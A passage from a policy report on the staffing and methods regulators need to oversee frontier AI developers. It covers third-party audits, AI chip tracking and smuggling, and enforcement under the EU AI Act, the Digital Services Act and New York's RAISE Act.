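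That investigation also shows how much can depend on persistence. The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they noticed gaps in the data, and the work grew to six days over three visits. OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. The researchers praised the access they eventually got, but a team with a fixed two-day schedule would have worked from incomplete records.

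METR does not take payment from the companies it reviews, although they give it free use of their models. This removes the motive that corrupted Gujarat's auditors, but the need for access can create a similar one, because an evaluator that examines AI developers from the inside has no work if they all stop inviting it. METR's record suggests that it has resisted this pressure so far. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. It also found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

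Voluntary audits also cover only the companies that agree to them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an outside assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. A voluntary scheme of this size would cover about a third of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. A company with something to hide would have the most reason to stay out, though companies that stay out are not necessarily careless.

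An office should therefore use voluntary reviews as a source of leads and methods, but still check the companies that volunteer almost as closely as it otherwise would. If companies faced less scrutiny from the regulator for inviting METR in, they would want reviewers who were easy to satisfy. The office can rely on evaluators more heavily once a statute gives them a right of entry and lets them report in full to the regulator.

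### How many evaluators there are

There seems to be no reliable count of people qualified to evaluate the most advanced models, but the number needed is easier to estimate. The table uses 44 working weeks a year and, as before, 66 person-weeks for a deep review.

| Task | Assumption | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| A yearly assessment of one question, like METR's at Anthropic | 12 developers, 28 person-weeks each | 8 |
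| Yearly audits in Illinois | 10 developers, 66 person-weeks each | 15 |
| Residents at the ratio used for nuclear sites | 12 developers, 2 people each | 24 |
| Residents at the ratio METR has at Anthropic | 12 developers, 6 people each | 72 |
| Deep yearly reviews of every developer of general-purpose models in the EU | 120 developers, 66 person-weeks each | 180 |

Giving each of a dozen developers six residents, as many as Anthropic has, would take 72 people, the same number as work in the AI Office's two enforcement teams. That is few by the standards of nuclear regulation, but it may be a lot for a field in which the same organizations work with many developers and governments. METR, for example, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and has a partnership with the UK's AI Security Institute in addition to its work for the EU.

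Outside auditing is probably limited more by a shortage of experienced people than by money. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, nearly seven times what New York has set aside to carry out the RAISE Act. But the companies under review want to hire the same people as the auditors. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the METR team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company during this period and turned down its offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Government offices also recruit from this small group, so a new evaluation body may simply take staff from a regulator.

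Secrecy rules could make the shortage worse. One measure under discussion would prevent evaluators stationed at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters. Each laboratory might need a specialist in biological weapons, for example, for only a few weeks a year, but under such a rule it would have to find its own or wait until the specialist had finished elsewhere.

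Illinois may need fewer AI specialists than the table suggests. Much of a compliance audit consists of checking whether a company's records match its written commitments, for example that it would run a test before the release date and have the right manager approve the result. Ordinary auditors do this in other industries. They would need a specialist to judge whether the test could have detected the danger, and an audit that skips that question could pass a developer whose tests are useless.

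## Can a few officers keep track of AI chips and data centres?

One reason to police AI developers' hardware as well as their models is that almost anyone can count chips, while judging whether a safety test could have detected a danger takes a specialist. Chips are also easier to track than a model, which is a file that someone can copy in minutes. They are physical objects with serial numbers, and the largest groups of chips used for training consume as much electricity as a city.

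The biggest sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Abilene site about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI finds such sites through company announcements, building permits and satellite images, and often estimates their power from the cooling equipment visible outside. About 80 percent of its estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI is a small research group and does this work from a desk, so a regulator could do it too.

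Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The chips in that count come from only five companies, and one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of Nvidia's chips.

The quantities are large, however, and growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, serves as a unit of computing power. The computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). At that rate, about 12 million of the 20.2 million were sold in 2025, and about 30 million more would be sold in 2026. The number of physical chips is lower, because one new chip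 can do the work of several H100s.

Epoch AI's list of large data centres covered only 26 percent of the world's AI computing power in March 2026. The list concentrates on sites of roughly 100 megawatts or more, and smaller ones are harder to find. Owners outside the top five had 29 percent of the total, or nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. A few officials could keep in touch with five large companies but would have much more trouble with the many smaller buyers.

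### The bureau that looks for exported chips

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, has been trying to keep track of AI chips for longer than any other agency. It licenses and polices exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Since 2022 these have included the most advanced AI chips, which companies may not sell to China without permission.

| Year | Positions in the whole bureau | Officers abroad |
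|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 403 | — |
| 2024 | 585 | About 11 |
| 2025 | — | 12 (June) |
| 2026 | About 629 | 25 |
| 2027 (requested) | 1,077 | 65 |

The figures for 2013 and 2024 come from *Export Controls* (2025), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The review found that the bureau had no long-term plan for how many people it needed and had last attempted one for the whole organisation in 2016. The Commerce Department agreed that it should have a plan but told the auditors in December 2025 that it would not respond further to their recommendations.

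The 1,077 positions in the 2027 request are the total, although Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* describes them as an addition. The White House's budget document, *Department of Commerce* (2026), gives the equivalent of 629 full-time staff for 2026 and 1,051 for 2027. The separate increases also support this reading. In the testimony *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of the bureau, asks for enforcement to grow by 370 positions, from 299 to 669. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) lists another 38 engineers and 40 analysts for tariff work. Adding these 448 new positions to the 629 gives 1,077.

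The 370 include 290 more enforcement agents. The 40 extra officers abroad are probably among those agents, because the 290 agents, 57 analysts and 23 support staff reported in Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) add up to 370.

An *end-use check* is a visit or inquiry to confirm that an exported item is where it should be and with the right user. The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, and officers abroad did about 88 percent of them, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. With about 12 officers abroad, that is roughly 135 checks each, or three every working week. At the same pace, 65 officers could do nearly 8,800 a year.

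These checks cover every kind of controlled export, not just AI chips. They are also thinly spread. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* describes a time when the bureau had officers in nine places abroad, with one responsible for Australia and all of South-East Asia, a region central to chip smuggling.

The bureau selected 174 of 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after shipment in the 2024 fiscal year, or about one in 10,300, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). That ratio understates coverage, because the total includes all exports, many of which presumably raise no security concern. The audit also found that 99 of the 642 checks selected over five years were still open in the bureau's database. Officers had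 never carried out 23 of those, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not put the Chinese companies on the bureau's watch list.

Managers learned of the missing checks only from the auditors, because the database could not alert them to overdue work. More officers would not have fixed this. A check that finds a violation achieves little if nobody acts on it, so for an office this small, a working case-tracking system may be as useful as several inspectors.

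### What a smuggler risks

The bureau's agents have more cases than they can handle. Each had an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads, according to the bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Peters, the bureau's enforcement chief, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026) that violators "exploit our limited numbers" by diverting more goods through more complicated networks, which is another example of the swamping problem.

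Peters also wants higher penalties. The largest civil fine for an export violation is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Under Becker's condition, a fine of twice the shipment's value deters a smuggler who makes a 30 percent profit on it only if the chance of paying the fine exceeds 15 percent. A shell company with no assets won't pay. Prison is a stronger threat, with sentences of up to 20 years, but GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* counts only about six American prosecutions for smuggling AI chips.

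The government argues that more agents would pay for themselves. In the 2025 fiscal year, enforcement had a budget of $87 million and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But most of the money comes from a few large companies. In the first six and a half months of the 2026 fiscal year, the bureau imposed over $258 million in civil penalties, and $252 million of that came from one settlement with Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories. If the bureau chose its cases by revenue, it would pursue companies like Applied Materials instead of the shell companies.

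Congress has not yet paid for the expansion. For 2026 the bureau asked for $303 million and got $235 million. For 2027 it wants $450 million, which a House bill would provide in full, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million. Neither is law yet, and according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a stopgap measure keeps spending largely at 2026 levels until 11 December and the next leader of the Senate committee wants another into January.

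### How many chips have reached China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, a range repeated in *Chip Smuggling* (2026) on the personal blog A Plebe's Site. That is between 1.4 and 8 percent of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by then. It may be about a third of China's total computing power for AI, or even most of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

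SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models where chips go after production, puts the figure at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to 1.5 to 2.1 million chips, depending on the chip model. The article adds that, according to SemiAnalysis, the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion.

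The top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom, which shows how little anyone knows about where the chips are. Direct evidence covers only a small part of even the low figure. C4ADS, an American non-profit, used trade records from 2022 to 2025 to trace $13.4 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It counted only shipments whose papers named the chip, and a careful smuggler would leave the name out.

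A comparison of two countries' customs records found far more. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz infers from the gap that about $3 billion of chips may have been smuggled this way. Other errors in customs records could also explain some of the gap, and it doesn't identify any smuggler. But the comparison needed no visit to either country, and it uses the same method that works so well for Danish taxes, checking one party's report of a transaction against another's.

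Inspection visits have proved easy to defeat. American prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other men sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in South-East Asia, and that servers worth $510 million went on to China. To get past inspections, they allegedly used a hairdryer to move serial-number stickers from real servers to dummies. More visits would not have exposed the dummies if inspectors checked only the stickers.

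Many of the inspectors do not work for the government. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept inspections, but GZERO reports that local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro often carry them out. Salespeople have even more reason than auditors in Gujarat to find nothing wrong. GZERO also reports that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

A simpler check, of the buyer's data-centre capacity, might have exposed the scheme. Officials told Bloomberg that the buyer, a Bangkok company called OBON, lacked the roughly 100 megawatts needed to run what it bought, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, so one analyst with a list of them could have asked where the servers were going.

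### Drawing chips at random from a register

If the bureau had a register of exported chips, it could pick some at random and ask to see them. The number of checks it would need can be calculated from the sampling formula in the discussion of random inspections, 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ. The table assumes that the register lists 3 million chips, that a check always detects a diverted chip, and that each officer makes 135 checks a year.

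| Share diverted | Chips diverted | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Officers needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300,000 | 29 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 299 | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 2,995 | 22 |
| 0.01% | 300 | 29,956 | 222 |

The current 25 officers could therefore find out within a year whether smugglers had diverted one chip in a thousand, if they did almost nothing else. Two or three officers would be enough to detect diversion on the scale that Epoch AI estimates. If inspectors missed half of the diverted chips, as they might if smugglers left dummy servers in their place, the office would need about twice as many checks.

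Targeting the checks would reduce the work further. Smugglers probably buy few chips through the five largest owners. If all the diverted chips are among the 29 percent held by other owners, Epoch AI's estimates imply that they make up 5 to 27 percent of that group. Officers would then almost certainly find at least one by checking 10 to 60 of those chips at random.

However, the officers have to select each chip independently, which may mean nearly 300 trips. Chips that one buyer installed together are likely to be either all in order or all gone, so checking 300 chips in a single building would reveal little more than checking one.

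The method cannot detect chips that are missing from the register. Suppose that companies have exported 3 million chips but the register lists only 2.9 million, because shell companies bought the other 100,000 and sent them to China. If every registered chip is where it should be, the office could make 300 checks or 300,000 and find nothing wrong, even though more than 3 percent of the exported chips had been smuggled. A voluntary register would have this gap, because smugglers would not register their chips.

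A better register would begin at the factory, because only a handful of companies design the chips and each knows the serial numbers of those it has sold. If the office draws a chip from that list to inspect and nobody can produce it, that counts as a finding, and the last known buyer has to explain it. The list would still need updating, because owners resell chips and chips break. A smuggler could report a working chip as scrapped, so the office would need some proof of destruction. The list would also leave out Huawei's chips, which the US does not control.

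### Checking what the chips were used for

Knowing where a chip is does not tell inspectors what it has computed. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for them to check whether anyone has used a large number of chips to train a model in breach of a rule or treaty, without making developers reveal the model itself.

First, software built into each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model held in the chip's memory. Second, the developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced the fingerprinted model. Third, governments track chips through the supply chain so that nobody can secretly collect a large number. Inspectors then take a sample of chips, read the fingerprints and ask for the matching training records. If the developer has no record that explains a fingerprint, it may have trained a model without reporting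 it.

Sampling suits this task because large training runs use many chips. If a secret run uses 20,000 of 2 million registered chips, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. A developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer. If the run uses 5,000 chips for four times as long, each check is a quarter as likely to find one, but inspectors who draw a new sample of 300 in each of the four periods make four times as many checks, so the overall chance is again 95 percent.

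Later work relies less on the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check what developers do with thousands of chips. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. With several methods, a flaw in one does not defeat the whole system. But many of the devices do not exist yet or are untested against a determined opponent.

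Since 2023, training has also come to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well. On a chip, much of this looks like ordinary use by customers, so it is harder to tell from a few fingerprints how much training took place. Shavit's proposal is therefore best read as an explanation of why a small team of inspectors could be enough in principle, not as a scheme that an office could adopt today.

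### Three ways to save visits

Governments have more immediate options for reducing the number of sites that officers have to visit.

| Method | What the office learns | Who does most of the work | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is | Chip maker | Who is using the chip |
| Cloud reporting | Who rents computing power, and how much | Cloud provider | Companies that use their own chips, and false customer names |
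| Licence for data centres serving Chinese companies | Who the customers will be, before the chips arrive | Applicant and licensing staff | Chips that buyers obtain under false pretences |

Location verification relies on the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) describes a scheme in which a server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it is not in China. A dummy server with a real sticker would fail this check because it has no key.

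The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require some form of location verification for controlled chips. It would be most useful for recent exports, since older chips may lack a suitable cryptographic key. It would also give an office a complete list of chips with almost no extra work, because the office could identify those that never respond by checking the maker's sales records.

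Location checks would not detect Chinese companies remotely using chips that are in a permitted country. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, the nominally Singaporean company Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. He estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

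Cloud providers could report such customers from their billing records. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report when one trains a large model. A year later President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. There are so few large providers that a handful of officials could read the reports. But an American rule of this kind would not cover a foreign provider like Megaspeed, and a customer could split its work among several providers so that none of them saw all of it.

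The licence rule applies to foreign data centres through the chips they buy. Since 19 November 2026, the bureau has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Applicants must apply to the bureau, so officers don't need to search for the data centres, and the bureau can refuse a licence before anyone installs a chip.

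This moves work from inspectors to licensing staff, who are also busy. They processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, with an average wait of 62 days. Sheppard Mullin points out that the 2027 request includes nothing to reduce the licensing backlog. The rule also depends on applicants telling the truth about their customers, and a company that uses a shell company to hide its identity when buying chips can do the same when renting them.

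Location verification is probably the best of the three against smuggling, because it does not rely on anyone's honesty once the key is secure. For remote use, licences and cloud reports would work better together than either alone. The office could compare the customers named in a licence application with those on the provider's bills, and visit only when the lists differ.

### The problem of false alarms

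Industry objects that such systems will cast suspicion on honest companies. When officials said that Nvidia should have noticed OBON's lack of data-centre space, Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". It argued that a buyer may well order servers before it has anywhere to put them, because servers help young companies borrow money and secure data-centre space.

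That objection is a fair reason not to refuse such sales automatically, but officials can still ask about them. An honest start-up can show a lease, a building permit or an electricity contract, which an official can read in an afternoon. If the servers are still not running a year later, the official can ask again.

Location checks would also produce false alarms, because networks reroute traffic, operators take chips offline for repairs, and some secure data centres have no outside connection. If the system tested 3 million chips a month and one in 1,000 failed for reasons like these, there would be about 3,000 false alarms a month, while 25 officers can make about 280 visits in that time.

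How serious a problem false alarms are depends on how much smuggling there is. If smugglers have diverted 1 percent of the chips and every diverted chip triggers an alarm, the system raises about 33,000 alarms a month, of which 91 percent are genuine. If the share falls to 0.01 percent, only 300 of about 3,300 alarms are genuine, or 9 percent. At the smuggling rates Epoch AI estimates, false alarms are a minor problem, but they would become a serious one if the system reduced smuggling.

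An office can also rule out most false alarms remotely. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer, so one fast reply is enough to show that the chip is nearby, even if many others are slow. If one chip in a hall of 5,000 stops replying, it has probably failed, but if all 5,000 stop on the same day, the owner should be able to explain why. Data centres without an outside connection could have a test device on site or accept visits instead.

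The response to an alarm matters more than the number of alarms. If the chip shut itself down, one false alarm in a hospital or a bank could do great harm, and companies would have good reason to resist the whole system. A false alarm takes up only a few minutes of the owner's time if the response is an email, followed by a visit only after several emails go unanswered.

### When training no longer needs one big building

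Tracking is easier while developers train their largest models at a few enormous sites. Developers can already divide some training among several data centres, and better methods would let them use more and smaller ones. A regulator that looked only for large buildings would then miss some training runs. A 1,000-megawatt site is visible from space, but if a developer used a hundred 10-megawatt sites instead, each would look like an ordinary data centre and fall far below the size that Epoch AI tracks.

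Records of chips and customers would lose less of their value if a training run were split across sites, because the run would still need about as much computing power. A developer that rents from one provider in twenty cities is still billed by one company. The hardest case would be many small owners in different countries, each with too few chips to attract attention. To notice that they were working on the same model, an office would have to combine records from several governments, and a register of large sites only would not help.

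## What can a small office do when a large company resists?

Once a regulator has found a violation, it still has to get the company to stop, and most regulators begin by asking. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite used an *enforcement pyramid* to explain when asking works. Persuasion is the base, where a regulator settles most of its cases. The levels above it are warning letters, fines, criminal charges and, at the top, the loss of the company's licence. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up when the company refuses to cooperate and back down when it starts to cooperate.

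Few cases end in the most severe penalties, but whether companies expect the regulator to use them affects all the others. A company can ignore a letter if it expects nothing to follow, but if it expects the regulator to escalate, it may as well comply early and avoid the fine and legal bills. The regulator also needs penalties between a letter and a closure, because companies know that a regulator with only those two options will rarely dare to close one down.

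Persuasion takes little staff time, so the pyramid suits a small office as long as few companies resist. Suppose an office oversees a dozen developers and has only enough lawyers to take one of them through a full case at a time. A developer that resists alone can be sure the office will pursue it. If six resist together, each has a one-in-six chance of being pursued, and resisting may become worthwhile. This is the same swamping problem as before, but caused by a shortage of lawyers rather than inspectors.

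### The EU's steps, in order

The AI Office starts with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If they fail, the AI Act gives it these steps:

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | It needs them to assess compliance |
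| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts | The answers were insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Tell the developer to comply or to reduce a risk | For risk reduction, an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern |
| Withdrawal (Article 93) | Tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | "Necessary and appropriate" |
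| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently and has had a hearing |

The Commission can fine a developer without first ordering it to withdraw a model. Withdrawal will often be the harsher penalty. For example, a developer that earns a fifth of its revenue from one model in Europe would lose far more by withdrawing it there than by paying a fine of 3 percent of its revenue.

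The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations, can give evaluators access to everything the developer's own employees can see, as well as the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators are testing. METR has no comparable powers at Anthropic, where it works by invitation.

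The middle steps of the ladder are weaker, however. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can tell a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation, which requires the scarcest staff. The Commission can also order a developer to comply with the duties that all general-purpose models share, but the article does not mention the stricter duties for models with systemic risk. An office with too few testers could therefore have to choose between sending another letter and taking drastic action.

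In an emergency, the office can take interim measures before it opens a formal case, including keeping a model off the market. The procedural regulation allows this if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the Act.

If the pyramid works, most disputes will end in commitments. A developer can offer to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the developer breaks the commitment or gave misleading information. Even before anything has gone wrong, the Commission treats developers differently depending on whether they signed the voluntary code of practice. Christoph notes that signatories can expect more trust, and other developers can expect more requests for information.

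A developer may also argue that the rules do not yet apply to its model. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini.

### What the fines can deter

Christoph writes that the EU caps fines at 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million for developers that withhold information or refuse access. The text of *Article 101* instead sets a single cap of 3 percent or €15 million for all violations. The single cap is the better design, because under a lower cap for withholding information, a developer with alarming test results could save money by hiding them and paying the smaller fine.

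New York caps penalties at fixed sums, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. DIGIT itself can impose only $1,000 a day, which would take almost three years to reach $1 million. It can impose these fines, after notice and a hearing, for a missing disclosure statement or for false information that a developer fails to correct.

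The table applies the deterrence condition, p × F > g, at a detection probability of 5 percent. It compares the smallest "large" developer, which has revenue of $500 million, to one with revenue of $20 billion.

| Rule and developer | Highest fine | Share of yearly revenue | Violations deterred if worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation, $500 million | $1 million | 0.2% | $50,000 |
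| New York, repeat violation, $500 million | $3 million | 0.6% | $150,000 |
| EU, $500 million | About $17 million (€15 million) | 3.4% | About $850,000 |
| New York, repeat violation, $20 billion | $3 million | 0.015% | $150,000 |
| EU, $20 billion | $600 million | 3% | $30 million |

Better detection would help New York only up to a point. Even if the state caught every violation, a $3 million fine would not deter a company that stood to gain more than that from breaking the law. The smallest large developer takes in $3 million in a little over two days. A company that skipped a slow safety test to release its model two weeks early could gain several times the fine.

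Penalties can add up, though. EconoTimes reports that the $3 million applies to each subsequent violation, so a developer that failed to file four quarterly reports might owe $10 million if a court counted them separately. In both summaries, the penalties apply to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents.

The EU's figures are also maximums. Article 101 requires the Commission to weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the violation and to keep the fine proportionate. When the Commission fined the online marketplace AliExpress in July 2026, it took into account that enforcement of the relevant law was at an early stage, according to *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026). The first developers to break the AI Act may get lower fines for the same reason.

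### How one case can fill an office

A company that refuses to settle can take up much of a regulator's time. Suppose a contested case occupies ten officials for two years. The 35-person office from the earlier examples has 17.5 staff-years for casework each year, so one such case leaves it with 7.5, enough for five deep reviews instead of about 12. With 120 companies to oversee, the detection probability falls from 5 percent to about 2 percent, so one company's decision to fight makes violations less risky for the other 119. Two such cases at once would need more staff than the office has for all its casework.

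The AI Office is better placed, with 72 people in its two enforcement teams. If they spend half their time on casework, its planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic would still take 20 of the 36 staff-years available, on the same assumption.

Much of this work comes from the company's right to defend itself. The Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, which is limited to 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file, and officials may have to settle disputes over which documents are confidential. The company can appeal the decision to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

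A developer cannot simply wait for the case to expire. The Commission has five years from the end of the violation to impose a fine, and each request for information or other formal step restarts the clock, up to a total of ten years. The clock also stops while the EU's courts review the Commission's decision. Delay still helps the developer if it can keep selling the model in the meantime.

The company also holds most of the evidence. The decision that fined X, Elon Musk's social network, in December 2025 shows what the Commission can gather from outside. The 183-page decision draws on X's answers, independent studies and the Commission's own tests, according to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026). X had to let the public search its archive of advertisements. Officials found that every search took 3 minutes and 20 seconds, even when the report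 was empty, because the page checked for updates 100 times at two-second intervals. When a French research institute looked in the archive for advertisements shown to a sample of users, it found only 58 percent of them, and the Commission's own research confirmed this.

Anyone with a browser could have timed those searches. The Commission called the violations "self-explanatory", and Fabbri infers that harder cases may need other methods. It is harder to establish whether a developer ran a safety test on an unreleased model, because the proof is on the company's servers. In its cases against X and TikTok, the Commission ordered the companies to preserve records. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act do not list such an order, so the AI Office should ask for copies of records early.

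### What happened under the Digital Services Act

X was the first company fined under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Christoph considers the DSA the closest precedent for the AI Office, because the Commission itself supervises the largest platforms and has similar powers over them. The dates in the table come from the European Commission's public list of cases, except the date of Meta's settlement, which comes from The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

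| Company | Case opened | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok (TikTok Lite app) | April 2024 | Binding commitments, August 2024 | 3.5 months |
| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 19 months |
| X | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | Nearly 24 months |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | Commitments on some points, June 2025; €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 months |
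| Meta | April 2024 | Commitments on some points, November 2026; other parts continue | 31 months so far |

The three fines took about two years on average. By early December 2026, the Commission had opened more than a dozen cases and issued 20 preliminary findings of violations, but had fined only these three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Critics call this hesitant. The Commission replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines.

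The Commission had more than a tiny team working on the DSA. In 2024 alone, it hired 51 people for that work, sent about 100 requests for information and opened nine cases, Kroet reported. If it opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic this winter and they take as long, it will decide them around the end of 2028. By then both companies will probably have replaced the models under investigation several times. A fine could still deter others, but it would come too late to prevent any harm those models did.

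TikTok Lite shows how much faster a credible threat can work. The app rewarded users for activities such as watching videos. When the Commission opened its case, it announced the same day that it intended to impose interim measures, and TikTok suspended the rewards within two days. This is how Ayres and Braithwaite described the pyramid working, though it probably helped that the rewards were new and TikTok could easily do without them, whereas a developer would fight much harder for its main model.

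After a fine, the company must still submit a plan to fix the problem, a board of national regulators gives its opinion, and the Commission then decides. For X, this process took until July 2026, seven months after the fine. Jahangir reports that the board doubted that some of X's measures were sufficient, but that the Commission accepted the plan after further clarification.

Settlements can also fail. AliExpress had made binding commitments a year before its fine, but the Commission found that they lacked measurable targets and outside verification. Meta's commitments of November 2026 are easier to check. One requires that Facebook and Instagram users be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, instead of the previous 11 to 20. The AI Office should look for commitments that an official can verify quickly, such as this one and Ofcom's hash matching.

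### Leaving the fight to someone else

In New York, one office, DIGIT, reads the reports and another goes to court. The Attorney General's new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, EconoTimes reports. Its incoming head, Cristy Phillips, comes from the Attorney General's Economic Justice Division, and the unit was still hiring in November. This division of work lets DIGIT keep reading filings while the unit fights a long case. But DIGIT depends on prosecutors who have their own priorities, and its own penalty of $1,000 a day is a weak threat if they are busy.

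Attorneys general from different states can also sue together under other laws, where the RAISE Act's caps do not apply. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle a suit by a majority of US states, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. The states had accused it of designing Instagram and Facebook to hook children and of concealing its research on the harm. The settlement is about 17 times the three DSA fines combined. But the case concerned harm to a great many children, and an AI developer that had only filed a false safety report would be unlikely to face anything comparable.

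The AI Office in Brussels can get help from colleagues who enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA). Under that law, the Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 of Grok, the chatbot built into X, and designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August. DSA fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's cap. But the DSA covers services that the public uses, so it is little help with a dangerous model that a developer runs only internally.

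Private lawsuits need no officials, but the RAISE Act gives individuals no right to sue under it, so victims would have to rely on ordinary liability law and show that the developer was responsible for their loss. Developers might also claim protection under Section 230, a US law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says some legal scholars think Section 230 will not cover tools like ChatGPT, which write the content themselves.

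Liability deters best when victims can tell who harmed them and the company can pay. It is much weaker against a disaster that would bankrupt the company, and it does nothing about a violation that has not yet hurt anyone.

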